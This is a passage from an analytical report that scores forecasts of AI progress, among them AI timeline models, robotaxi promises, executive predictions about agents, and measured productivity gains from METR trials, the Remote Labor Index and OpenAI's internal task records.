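| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

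Several things pushed the dates back in 2025. GPT-5 was not the large jump some forecasters had thought possible, and Redwood Research described the year's progress as only somewhat faster than the historical rate. A METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. In December the AI Futures Project replaced its timeline model. *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the new model, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The size of this speedup surprised the group eleven months later.

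AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the shift back. Time horizons had grown faster than expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That second change was based on his judgement of one model and shortened his forecast without any change in the trend.

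A method added in August doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that programmers' uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2 (working twice as fast), a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model produces an earlier date partly because it lets AI speed up its own development.

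After METR's report, the authors took the futures their model had already simulated and kept only those with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Half of these had a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves little trust because it comes from a small group of runs of a model that had just been badly wrong, and the authors weren't sure why. The simpler methods are better, but their agreement is weaker evidence because several of them use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself.

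Others who read the same report changed their forecasts less. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he is less convinced that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

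Since August, the forecasts have described what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down, a prediction that comes true late won't count as a miss. This condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, since someone will have to decide how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

### titotal's objections to the timeline model

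The most detailed criticism of the original model came in June 2025 from titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name. One of titotal's main targets was the assumption, in one version of the model, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D

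With D at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, almost regardless of the starting point. If the target is 15 doublings away, making today's agents a thousand times worse would put it 25 doublings away but delay the model's date by only about 1.3D, or six months. Data on how good AI is now therefore has little effect on the forecast. titotal also thought the forecasters had given far too little justification for this curve, and objected that a graph they had circulated did not match their model.

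The authors made corrections and apologised for updating the model without announcing it. They maintained that the model was still the best timeline forecast available and challenged critics to produce a better one. titotal had also remarked that the model's dates were years later than the story's. The authors replied that the medians were 2029 and 2030, but the model still gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

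titotal was right about the mathematics, and the authors have since come most of the way to accepting the point. In August 2026 they listed, among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, that people disagree about how sharply the curve should bend and that this leads to vastly different predictions. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and he used 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

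But a flawed model can still give a roughly correct date. AI research did speed up in 2026, and anyone who concluded from titotal's critique that short timelines were baseless would have had little reason to expect it. The critique was about whether the model's confidence was justified, which is separate from how fast AI would improve.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He went through it this year with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk.

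| Year in the essay | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI earns enough to repay training costs of over $100 million | Right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chip restrictions | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| 2024 | Models stop getting much bigger, and the chip shortage eases | Wrong; some bigger models appeared and the shortage got worse |
| 2025 | Developers improve results by running models for longer in "bureaucracies" | Right; these closely resemble today's agent scaffolding |
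| 2025 | Agents browse the internet and use computers for long periods, after training on games such as Diplomacy | Right about the agents, wrong about the training |
| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant" begins | Right |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet along political lines | Mostly wrong |

Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" but thought Kokotajlo had overestimated how fast things happen in the physical world. He agreed about chip factories but denied any general pattern, since he had also predicted that there would be no self-driving cars and had slightly underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He accepted that he was probably wrong about propaganda but wondered whether it might be happening unseen, which would be hard to disprove.

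Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is the best long-range forecast about agents so far. He foresaw the move from text predictors to chatbots to agents, and roughly when each would come, though he admits to some luck with the exact years. The essay gives no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration. People also reread it because it turned out well and its author became prominent, while nobody has collected the other scenarios from 2021. It is therefore weak evidence about scenarios in general, though it is good evidence of Kokotajlo's skill. In the AI Digest survey, which used fixed questions, he ranked 41st of 421, a good result but a less striking one.

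### The "drop-in remote worker"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a long essay called "Situational Awareness" that it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. He expected something like a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could onboard like a new employee and that could message colleagues, use the usual software, and spend weeks completing a project alone.

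Nathan Delisle checked the essay's arithmetic in June 2025 and found that computing power was growing and algorithms were improving at roughly the predicted rate. Jamie Harris reviewed a broader set of its claims in March 2026 and was less favourable about its predictions of AI's effects. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue of around $100 billion a year, but Harris's most generous count came to about $60 billion. Harris also noted that although models had reached the expected benchmark scores, people had not experienced the sudden leap that the essay described.

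The predicted remote worker isn't due for another year if "by 2027" means by the end of that year. If it means by 1 January, the prediction has almost certainly failed. GPT-6 Astra can finish about half of METR's well-specified tasks that take a person a week, and on current trends agents will do as well on month-long tasks in spring 2027. So the part about long projects may well come true on time, at least for software. But a new employee also has to pick up unstated context and notice when a result makes no sense, and by November no model had met the standard for employees on Epoch AI's ordinary staff tasks.

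## Public predictions by company leaders and critics

Aschenbrenner described what the remote worker he predicted would do, but most public predictions about agents are a sentence from an interview, an earnings call or a blog post, with a rough date and no probability. Scoring them on two readings is fairest. The strict reading is what an ordinary listener would have expected to see, and the generous reading is the weakest claim the words can honestly support.

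### Promises about driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of such promises. DARPA's land vehicle drove itself along roads in the 1980s, but companies only began promising driverless cars to the public around 2012.

| Who and when | Promise | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | "You can count on one hand" the years until ordinary people can experience these cars | Missed by three years; Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 | Met in April 2017, when volunteers began riding with a safety driver |
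| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2015 | "Full autonomy in about three years" | Missed | Missed; a limited service without supervisors came in 2026 |
| Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Missed; Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 | Missed; the Teslas on the road in 2020 still needed drivers |
| Musk, January 2025 | "Unsupervised" paid rides in Austin in June | Missed; a Tesla employee rode in the front seat | Met; paid rides began on 22 June |
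| Musk, July 2025 | Autonomous rides for "probably half the population of the U.S." by December | Missed | Missed |
| Musk, January 2026 | Service in "dozens of major cities by the end of the year" | Almost certain to miss; eight cities had unsupervised cars in November | The same |

Brin allowed up to five years for something that took eight, a pace ratio of about 0.6. Musk's 2015 promise was much further off. Even if Tesla's small 2026 service counts as full autonomy, it took more than ten years instead of three, a ratio below 0.3.

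Musk has made at least 32 dated statements about self-driving Teslas that came due by the end of 2025. Of these, 28 failed and three came partly true. The only clear success was a prediction that a car would drive itself from the factory to its buyer, which he made the same month it happened. Musk often added that regulators might cause delays, which on a generous reading excuses some of the misses. But in 2015 he was explicitly talking about the technology, which wasn't ready either.

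Other executives' predictions were also far too early. Roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reproduces a chart of 20 predictions that industry leaders made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those had come true, even after its deadline.

### Robotaxi services in late 2026

Driverless taxi services did arrive and are now growing quickly. Waymo's service reached 14 US cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). California had about 1.5 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

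Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, and by August 2026 it had passed 200 million. Tesla announced in December that it had reached 10 million, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes miles with a supervisor on board. In October, Tesla's unsupervised total was about 3.3 million. Musk declared victory that month after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally.

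Waymo's cars still depend on people. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send camera images to remote staff, who tell it how to proceed. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the weakness of this arrangement. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

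On ordinary days the cars need help much less often. In January, Brooks wrote that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles. In the California data that Hubbard analysed, the cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September, or about once every 200 miles. The two figures may not be comparable, because staff might also advise a car that hasn't stopped. Still, it now looks doubtful that serious interventions happen every few miles.

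Taxis with nobody at the wheel, as promised, now make about 51,000 trips a day in California alone, but the promise of cars that never need a human remains unmet.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year. Many readers thought them very pessimistic at the time. He has graded them every January since, without changing the original wording, and plans to continue until 2050.

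| Prediction from January 2018 | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | No earlier than 2021 | Right, but only just; Waymo opened in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| A wider service in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Right; Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Open, probably right |
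| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | About eight years too late, if remote help is allowed |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right in Brooks's view, but disputable |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in wide use | 2025 | Too early, in Brooks's view |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | No earlier than 2025 | Right as worded, but Brooks had expected more progress |

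Brooks's record is excellent, partly because of the format of his predictions. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens too soon, so it stays correct if the event never happens. Brooks says he was slightly too optimistic overall, but that doesn't lower his score on such predictions.

Brooks's clearest miss was a prediction that proved too pessimistic. In 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had not expected before 2032, but he objected that humans were still in the loop. By mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he was accepting services with remote helpers for a separate prediction about 50 cities, because "the world has changed". By that standard, the San Francisco service arrived in less than half the time he had predicted.

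He was also generous to himself about his prediction of the "next big thing" after deep learning. He gives himself credit for large language models, which took off in 2023, but his own account of how they work shows that they are a form of deep learning.

Brooks's newest predictions have also started to go wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". He also said he wouldn't be surprised if it never arrived. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin that September, and by the end of October it made up half of Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Texas, though the fleet is small.

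### Agents that "join the workforce"

The best-known prediction about office agents comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In his January 2025 blog post "Reflections", he wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quoted the sentence correctly but opened with the claim that agents "will" join the workforce. Many later critics have judged Altman by that stronger claim.

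Other leaders made similar statements that month or soon after. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, expected ChatGPT to start "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in forms and booking hotels. Marc Benioff of Salesforce predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia called agents "the new digital workforce", as Fortune (2025) reported. Huang's statement can't be scored because it has no date and describes the present, and Benioff's has no clear threshold.

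A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport took a strict view in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* and concluded that none of it had happened. Coding agents had become very good, but nothing comparable existed for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT's agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu. One failure shows little about how often agents fail, but Newport's broader conclusion about 2025 was sound.

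OpenAI's own records support him. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the typical researcher at the company used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. By then the agents' total running time also exceeded human working hours, which it had not done before June. If agents had not transformed work at OpenAI by the end of 2025, they had probably not transformed it at many other companies.

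Altman was right if his prediction is read generously, with weight on the words "may" and "first". Some software companies were certainly using agents for real work in 2025, as Claude Code's revenue showed. But it is probably fairer to say that he was about a year early for programmers. The developer Simon Willison (2026) called 2026 the year that "agentic engineering really took off", at OpenAI and nearly everywhere else. The prediction is still not true for most other office workers.

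### Ninety per cent of code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but if he meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a little over 60% of US computing and publishing firms use AI, so over a third were not using it more than a year after Amodei's deadline. Big firms write most of the code and are more likely to use AI, but that can't plausibly have brought AI's share of the world's code to 90% by September 2025.

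If Amodei meant code at Anthropic, he may have been right. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true inside the company and at some of its customers. Outsiders can't verify this, and the answer depends on whether the count includes test scripts and throwaway experiments or only code that goes into products.

Even if AI wrote 90% of code, people would still have work to do, because writing code is only part of producing it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Amodei had said that programmers would still be needed, but a listener who took his prediction to mean they would soon have little to do would have been badly misled.

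### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman set goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second, now due by March 2028.

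In its announcement, OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is believable by that definition, because GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a work week on well-specified tasks. On this generous reading, OpenAI met its goal on time.

On the strict reading, the goal has not been met, because a human intern does more than this. A good intern gradually learns how the group works, notices when a result looks odd, and needs less supervision by the end of the summer. OpenAI's agents still needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and they did almost none of the high-level planning. A careful intern would probably also have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment at Epoch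 AI.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published its own assessment of the result. The criticism is fair, although OpenAI also published figures that make its claim look weaker, including the one about interventions. The 2028 goal would be much easier to assess if OpenAI agreed now with an outside group on what a "legitimate" researcher must be able to do.

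### What the adoption surveys count

Altman predicted a change in companies' output, so surveys of businesses and employees should help show whether he was right. The main 2026 surveys produced three different results.

| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, in figures reported in December 2026 | A quarter of businesses use AI |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year; 16% use it daily |
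| McKinsey, August 2026 | 37% of companies report some effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before |

The Gallup figures come from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), and McKinsey's come from *The state of AI in 2026*. All of these surveys measure AI use in general, without separating out agents. Gallup's 53%, for example, includes an employee who asks a chatbot to reword an email once a month.

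The figures are therefore best treated as rough upper limits. If a quarter of US businesses use AI, at most about a quarter can be using agents, not counting businesses where staff use them without their managers' knowledge. This rules out the strongest version of the workforce prediction, in which agents are a normal part of most companies by now. It doesn't rule out a large effect in a few industries, because the Census figure weights a corner shop and a bank equally. McKinsey's flat 37% is evidence against a sudden change in profits across many companies, but even a tenfold increase in the effect at a company already counted wouldn't change that figure.

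In June 2025 the research and consulting firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. The prediction is still open and may never be properly settled, because nobody keeps a public list of agent projects and it is unclear whether a small pilot that simply ends counts as cancelled. It would also help to know what share of ordinary software projects companies cancel, since 40% might not be unusual. Gartner sells advice to companies that are deciding whether to start such projects, so it benefits if they believe the decision is difficult.

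### Karpathy's decade and Marcus's bets

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a widely quoted reply to the promises about 2025. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, he said that the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that the period was better described as "the Decade of the Agent". He still expected agents to do the work of an employee eventually, but thought that their faults would take about ten years to fix.

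Karpathy drew on his experience leading Tesla's work on self-driving software. He described progress there as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. If a car handles 90% of situations after two years, reaching 99% would take another two years, and reaching 99.9% two more. An impressive demonstration can therefore come many years before a product that people can trust.

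Read strictly, Karpathy's prediction was that agents would not match employees until around 2035, so it cannot be scored yet. The first year's evidence is somewhat against him, because the best measured time horizon rose from a few hours to about a work week, much faster than a ten-year wait would suggest. But no model had met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff by November 2026, and that standard is closer to what he meant. Read generously, he predicted that 2025 would not be the year of the agent and that agents would need several more years to do the full job, and he is right so far.

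Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has made more checkable predictions than most sceptics. In January 2025 he predicted that agents would be "endlessly hyped" that year but "far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses. This was mostly right, and *AI 2027*, which he would be unlikely to endorse, expected much the same. His prediction was weakest for programming, a large industry in which companies were already making serious money from agents.

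In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, and said he would concede if it could do three of them.

| What AI would not be able to do in 2029 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately what is happening | Open |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it | Open; models do well on questions about long texts |
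| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | No sign of it |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Not reliably |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check | Looks likely to fall; AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs of major results |

Marcus could still win, largely because of words such as "reliably" and "any". These words are reasonable, since people need cooks and programmers to be reliable, but they also make it easier for him to dispute a loss.

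According to Newport, he also said that the language models behind today's agents would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised. Agents built on language models have improved greatly since then. This is evidence against his claim but doesn't yet refute it, because the promised digital employee still doesn't exist.

### Incentives on both sides

A company leader who predicts an ambitious date benefits as soon as investors, customers or recruits believe it, and usually faces few consequences if the prediction fails. Musk's financial incentive is direct. Kothari notes that Musk's pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation. Some Tesla investors sued over his statements about self-driving, but a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting the company's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism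 too vague for investors to rely on.

However, some company predictions have been reliable. Waymo said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. Brooks, a critic of hype, wrote in January that Waymo tended to keep its promises and had a good chance of reaching ten cities in 2026. It had reached 14 by September. Waymo's promises covered only about a year, and it was already testing in many of the places it named. It also needs the trust of city governments, which would notice a broken promise.

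Critics have incentives too. Marcus writes books and a newsletter about the failings of AI, and readers who subscribe for criticism may not welcome concessions. Brooks runs a company whose warehouse robots work without remote operators, and he contrasts them with Waymo's cars in the same post that grades his predictions. Brooks deserves particular credit for dating his predictions, because a sceptic can avoid ever being wrong by giving no date.

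A predictor's incentives are a reason to check a prediction more carefully, but they can't show that it is false. Amodei had strong commercial reasons to exaggerate what AI would do for programmers, but the leading laboratories still moved in the direction he described.

### What selected quotations can prove

These quotations, like the famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, show that well-informed people can be wrong by many years, but they don't show how often company leaders or critics are wrong.

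A nearly complete record of one person's predictions on one subject supports a stronger conclusion. Musk has had one clear success in 32 attempts to predict self-driving Teslas, so his next date for them deserves very little confidence. This record doesn't justify the same doubt about Waymo or about Musk's rocket predictions, which need to be checked separately.

The State of AI Report is a useful comparison because it grades every prediction it makes, including the forgettable ones. With half credit for partial hits, its ten predictions about industry, such as products and company behaviour, scored 75%, while its four about investment and four about geopolitics scored 38%. With so few predictions, the gap may be partly luck. The report grades itself, but it publishes a reason for every grade.

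Many of its missed predictions came true later than it expected. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. It graded this as a miss in 2024, but the prediction came true soon afterwards.

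## Trials and workplace records: expected against actual help from agents

Altman's prediction that agents would change companies' output depends on uplift, the speed people gain by using AI. Researchers can measure it by giving people real work and allowing AI on only some of it. They can also have experts judge what agents produce, or count how many delegated tasks agents finish. The results have mostly been lower than people expected, but every method leaves out some of the work, which can change the results a lot.

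### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025 on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each developer picked tasks from their own to-do list, split large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Without the draw, developers would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it best, which would have made it impossible to separate the effect of AI from the ease of the work.

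When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Economists and machine-learning researchers also forecast the result. The table shows each group's expected change in completion time and the equivalent working speed, where 1 means no change.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
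| Machine-learning researchers' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result, 246 tasks | 19% more | 0.84 |

The trial is stronger evidence against these forecasts than for a slowdown. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true effect on this group could have been close to zero. But even a 2% increase is far from the forecast savings of 24% to 39%.

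Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for several of them. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were also large and full of unwritten conventions, which the models often missed. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading the ones they rejected.

These explanations also limit what the trial can show about other programmers. Someone new to a project might gain far more from AI than someone who has maintained it for five years. The best models at the time had a time horizon of about an hour, and the developers usually directed them closely, so the trial was only partly a test of agents. Because it measured time rather than the value of the work, it would also show no benefit if a developer used AI to write more thorough tests in the same number of hours.

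The finding about self-reports has held up best. After months of working with and without AI, the developers still misjudged its effect by 39 percentage points. A survey that asks employees how much time AI saves them could easily be off by that much. When METR (2026) ran its own survey of AI use in May, it asked about speed and value separately, because people can work faster on things that matter less. It also warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

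### The developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

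Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates suggest. Many of the keenest AI users stayed out of the study because they didn't want to do half of their work without it. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

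Leaving out even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of about half. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

METR had also worsened the selection bias by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50, though it thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long the original task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

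*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to estimate how much the missing work mattered. The overall speed-up in the data was about 6%. It rose to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI, though the paper doesn't present that figure as a best guess. The true speed-up could be higher still, because no reanalysis can recover data on people who never joined.

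If the result for the returning developers is roughly right, developers' early 2025 prediction of a 24% time saving was about a year too early. But METR regards the new data as very weak evidence about the size of the effect. It is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that everyone has to do. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back work that suits AI, but they would be less like developers' real jobs. METR could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or nothing, but then even more AI enthusiasts would probably refuse to take part.

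### More code, and whether anyone would accept it

Companies' own records avoid the recruitment problem because they cover people who would never join a trial. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day into their projects' shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this implies for research, of which coding is only a part. In a simple model where research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and the estimated uplift for Anthropic's researchers was above 2 in all of them.

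Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. The result also depends on assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. AI can easily write 200 lines where a person would have written 50. If half of all the new code were padding, the same simple model would give an uplift of exactly 2.

Another METR study gives some reason to worry about the quality of AI-written code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, they reviewed 296 contributions to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. About half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests weren't good enough to merge. LeadDev reports that the share that fell short was between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

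Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict, so as a baseline, the researchers mixed in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. If maintainers approved only two-thirds of the human changes, for example, an approval rate of 30% for AI changes would count as 45%. The finding that about half would fail already includes this adjustment. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the problem.

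The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments from the maintainer and revises the work, so the study doesn't show that half of AI-written code is useless. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the study affects how to read the forecasts of SWE-bench scores, because a forecaster who correctly predicted a score of 80% would have been badly wrong to add that maintainers would accept 80% of the solutions.

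### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to a much wider range of work, with human judges comparing agents' work with a professional's. The Decoder reports that the index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, which the organisers collected from 358 freelancers. Scale AI, which helped to build the index, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and $200. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives a total of over 6,000 hours, an average of at least 25 hours per project, so a few projects must be very long.

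The first results came out in October 2025, and UNU's *Beyond the Hype* lists the leading agents' scores. The July 2026 scores come from The Decoder.

| Agent | Results published | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
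| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

Manus's 2.5% was six projects out of 240. Fable 5's score is also reported as 15.8%, a difference of less than one project. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, rightly calls the rise since October a significant improvement, since the best score grew more than sixfold in about nine months. It doubled roughly every three and a half months, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizons. But in July, the best agent's work on five out of six projects wasn't good enough for a client.

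Claude Opus 4.6's results show that a time horizon is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of work. On METR's software tasks it had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, almost the same length as the median project here. It passed one in 24 projects, but would have been expected to pass about half if that horizon were a general measure of working ability. Part of the reason for the gap is that many of the projects involve 3D models, drawings or video, and that human judges are stricter than automatic tests. METR had warned that horizons on other kinds of work could be very different.

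### Delegated research at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents. These tasks are closer to real use than benchmark tasks are, because the researchers wanted the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
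|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed 75% of these coding tasks. That overstates the failures, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in, perhaps with a single correction.

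For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from records of researchers' sessions whether the agent had done what the researcher wanted. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, leaving these out makes agents look better than they are. OpenAI changed the method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series.

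The larger difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, the overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 47% if monitoring grew from a tenth of the delegated work to four-tenths and serving code made up the rest. The real improvement could also be larger than the figures suggest. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, and delegating harder work lowers the success rate. The published totals don't show which effect was stronger, though a rise from 13% to 35% on the longer tasks is probably too big to come only from changes in what researchers delegate.

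Developers in METR's second trial held back the tasks on which AI would help most, so the trial probably understated the benefit. OpenAI's researchers presumably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the company's success rates probably overstate what agents could do with a researcher's whole workload.

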